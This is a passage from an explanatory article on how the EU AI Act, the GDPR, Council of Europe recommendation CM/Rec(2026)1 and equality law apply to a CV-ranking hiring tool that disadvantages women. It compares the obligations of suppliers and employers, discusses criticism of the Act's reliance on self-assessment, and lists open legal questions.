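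The company cannot avoid the high-risk duties by arguing that a recruiter makes the final choice. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a hiring tool may still be high-risk if it materially influences that choice. This software determines which CVs the recruiter reads. The Act has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but the exception never covers profiling. The Commission's guidance lets the company classify its software without much doubt.

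If the supplier first sold the software in 2026 and does not change its design, the high-risk duties may never apply to it. Suppose instead that the supplier launches a new version in 2028. The texts then have these consequences:

| Stage | AI Act | CM/Rec(2026)1 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The supplier examines its data for bias and takes appropriate measures | States require an impact assessment and a record of measures against bias |
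| Before use | The employer informs staff and their representatives, but needs no fundamental rights impact assessment | The employer assesses the impact on equality too |
| During use | Competent staff oversee the ranking | States strongly encourage continuous testing and audits |
| After a rejection | The applicant can ask for an explanation and complain to the market surveillance authority | States provide remedies, including compensation, and consider collective action |
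| Investigation | A listed equality body can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority | States consider letting the equality body test the software |

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and are based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III. It can apply even if a recruiter genuinely read the application, which closes a gap in Article 22 of the GDPR. An applicant might learn that the software ranked her lower because of four years of part-time work, but she would not learn how many women it ranked below the top 100.

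An equality body could get closer to that figure. The documentation should describe how the supplier examined the data for bias. If that is not enough, Article 77 lets the equality body ask the authority to organise a test. If the supplier never compared men with women, it has probably breached Article 10. The authority could then order it to correct the system, but the applicant would need national discrimination law to get compensation, because the Act does not provide it.

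Nothing in the right-hand column binds the employer or the state, and the EU held that it should not go beyond the AI Act. In employment, however, the Act allows member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. A parliament could rely on this to require impact assessments from private employers, although it would have to consider whether "workers" includes job applicants.

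None of this settles whether a ratio of 0.5 is unlawful, so the employer could satisfy every procedural duty in the table and still have to argue the point in court. It may argue that only 100 of the men and 35 of the women met the requirements in its advertisement. If everyone in the top 100 was qualified, the software selected 75% of the qualified men and 71% of the qualified women, and the ratio rises to 0.95. The applicant may reply that one of those requirements, five years of full-time experience, itself excludes more women than men.

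### How the new texts compare with the proposal

| | 2018 proposal | Commission guidelines | CM/Rec(2026)1 | Equality-body guidelines and tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues them | Regulators | The EU's executive | Council of Europe governments | Outside experts |
| Underlying law | A new law on AI discrimination | A law modelled on product safety | Human-rights treaties | The AI Act and equality law |
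| Level of detail | Specific, concrete requirements | Many examples of what the Act covers | Procedures and powers, without figures | Advice and steps for investigating a case |
| Revision | Regular evaluation | When the Commission considers it necessary | Review of implementation, with no date | The project has ended |
| Enforcement | Regulators | Mainly market surveillance authorities | National law, if states change it | Equality bodies, through their existing powers |

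The institutions have adopted the form of the 2018 proposal more fully than its content. Zuiderveen Borgesius wanted legislatures to examine what AI changes in each sector separately. Annex III singles out sectors, but Article 10 applies the same rules to a hiring tool and to a system that allocates public benefits. The Commission could still write separate compliance guidance for each sector.

### Criticism and replies

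Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025) criticises the Act's dependence on self-assessment. Manufacturers mostly check their own products, and among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The supplier of the CV software would therefore choose how to measure bias and decide whether it had passed. In the Act's defence, the supplier must document its choices, which an authority can examine later, and requiring outside approval for every hiring tool would need many more qualified assessors. But this defence depends on authorities inspecting systems without waiting for a complaint, because applicants seldom know enough to make one.

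In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the AI Act for two years. Regulation 2026/1744 supports part of their case, stating that missing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies can reasonably object to being fined for failing to meet requirements that nobody has specified. The objection is weaker for discrimination, because employers have been bound by the ban on indirect discrimination for decades and can count how many men and women their software selects without a European standard.

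*AI and Algorithmic Recruitment Systems under EU Law* (Parviainen, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Turku, makes both complaints in its subtitle, "Compliance Complexity and Inadequate Protection". Both problems appear in the CV example, where the employer has to consult the AI Act, the GDPR, discrimination law and guidance on each, while the applicant still lacks the figures she needs. Joint guidelines could reduce the complexity by setting out one procedure for all three laws, but they could not create a right to those figures.

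Xenidis's 2025 report for the Council of Europe identified gaps in legal protection against algorithmic discrimination. Building on that report, Shrishak and Pénicaud list a lack of awareness, little meaningful information about the systems public authorities use, difficult access to justice and no standard way of governing those systems. Their guidelines and the later tool help with awareness and procedure. Improving information and access to justice depends more on whether states act on the provisions they have only promised to consider.

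Computer scientists cannot simply supply the missing threshold. Weerts, Xenidis, Tarissan and colleagues warn in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) that the overlap between technical measures of fairness and legal ideas of discrimination is often unclear, which leads to misunderstandings between the two fields.

### Questions still open

The Commission could answer some of the remaining questions in its guidelines on compliance, while others need a legislature or a court:

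- How large a difference between groups is too large, and does the answer change with the number of applicants?
- Should an employer compare all applicants or only the qualified ones, and who decides which qualifications are necessary?
- Which measure of fairness applies in which sector?
- How much accuracy must a company give up for a less discriminatory model?
- When is a data set "sufficiently representative" if few women have ever applied for the job?
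- Does retraining a system end the grace period for products already on the market?
- What must a deployer do when it finds a difference that only the supplier can correct?

The last question could come up often, because most employers and small lenders buy their software. The engineering company could stop using the ranking, read more CVs by hand or press the supplier to change the model. If it keeps using the ranking while it waits, there will be a record that it knew about the difference.
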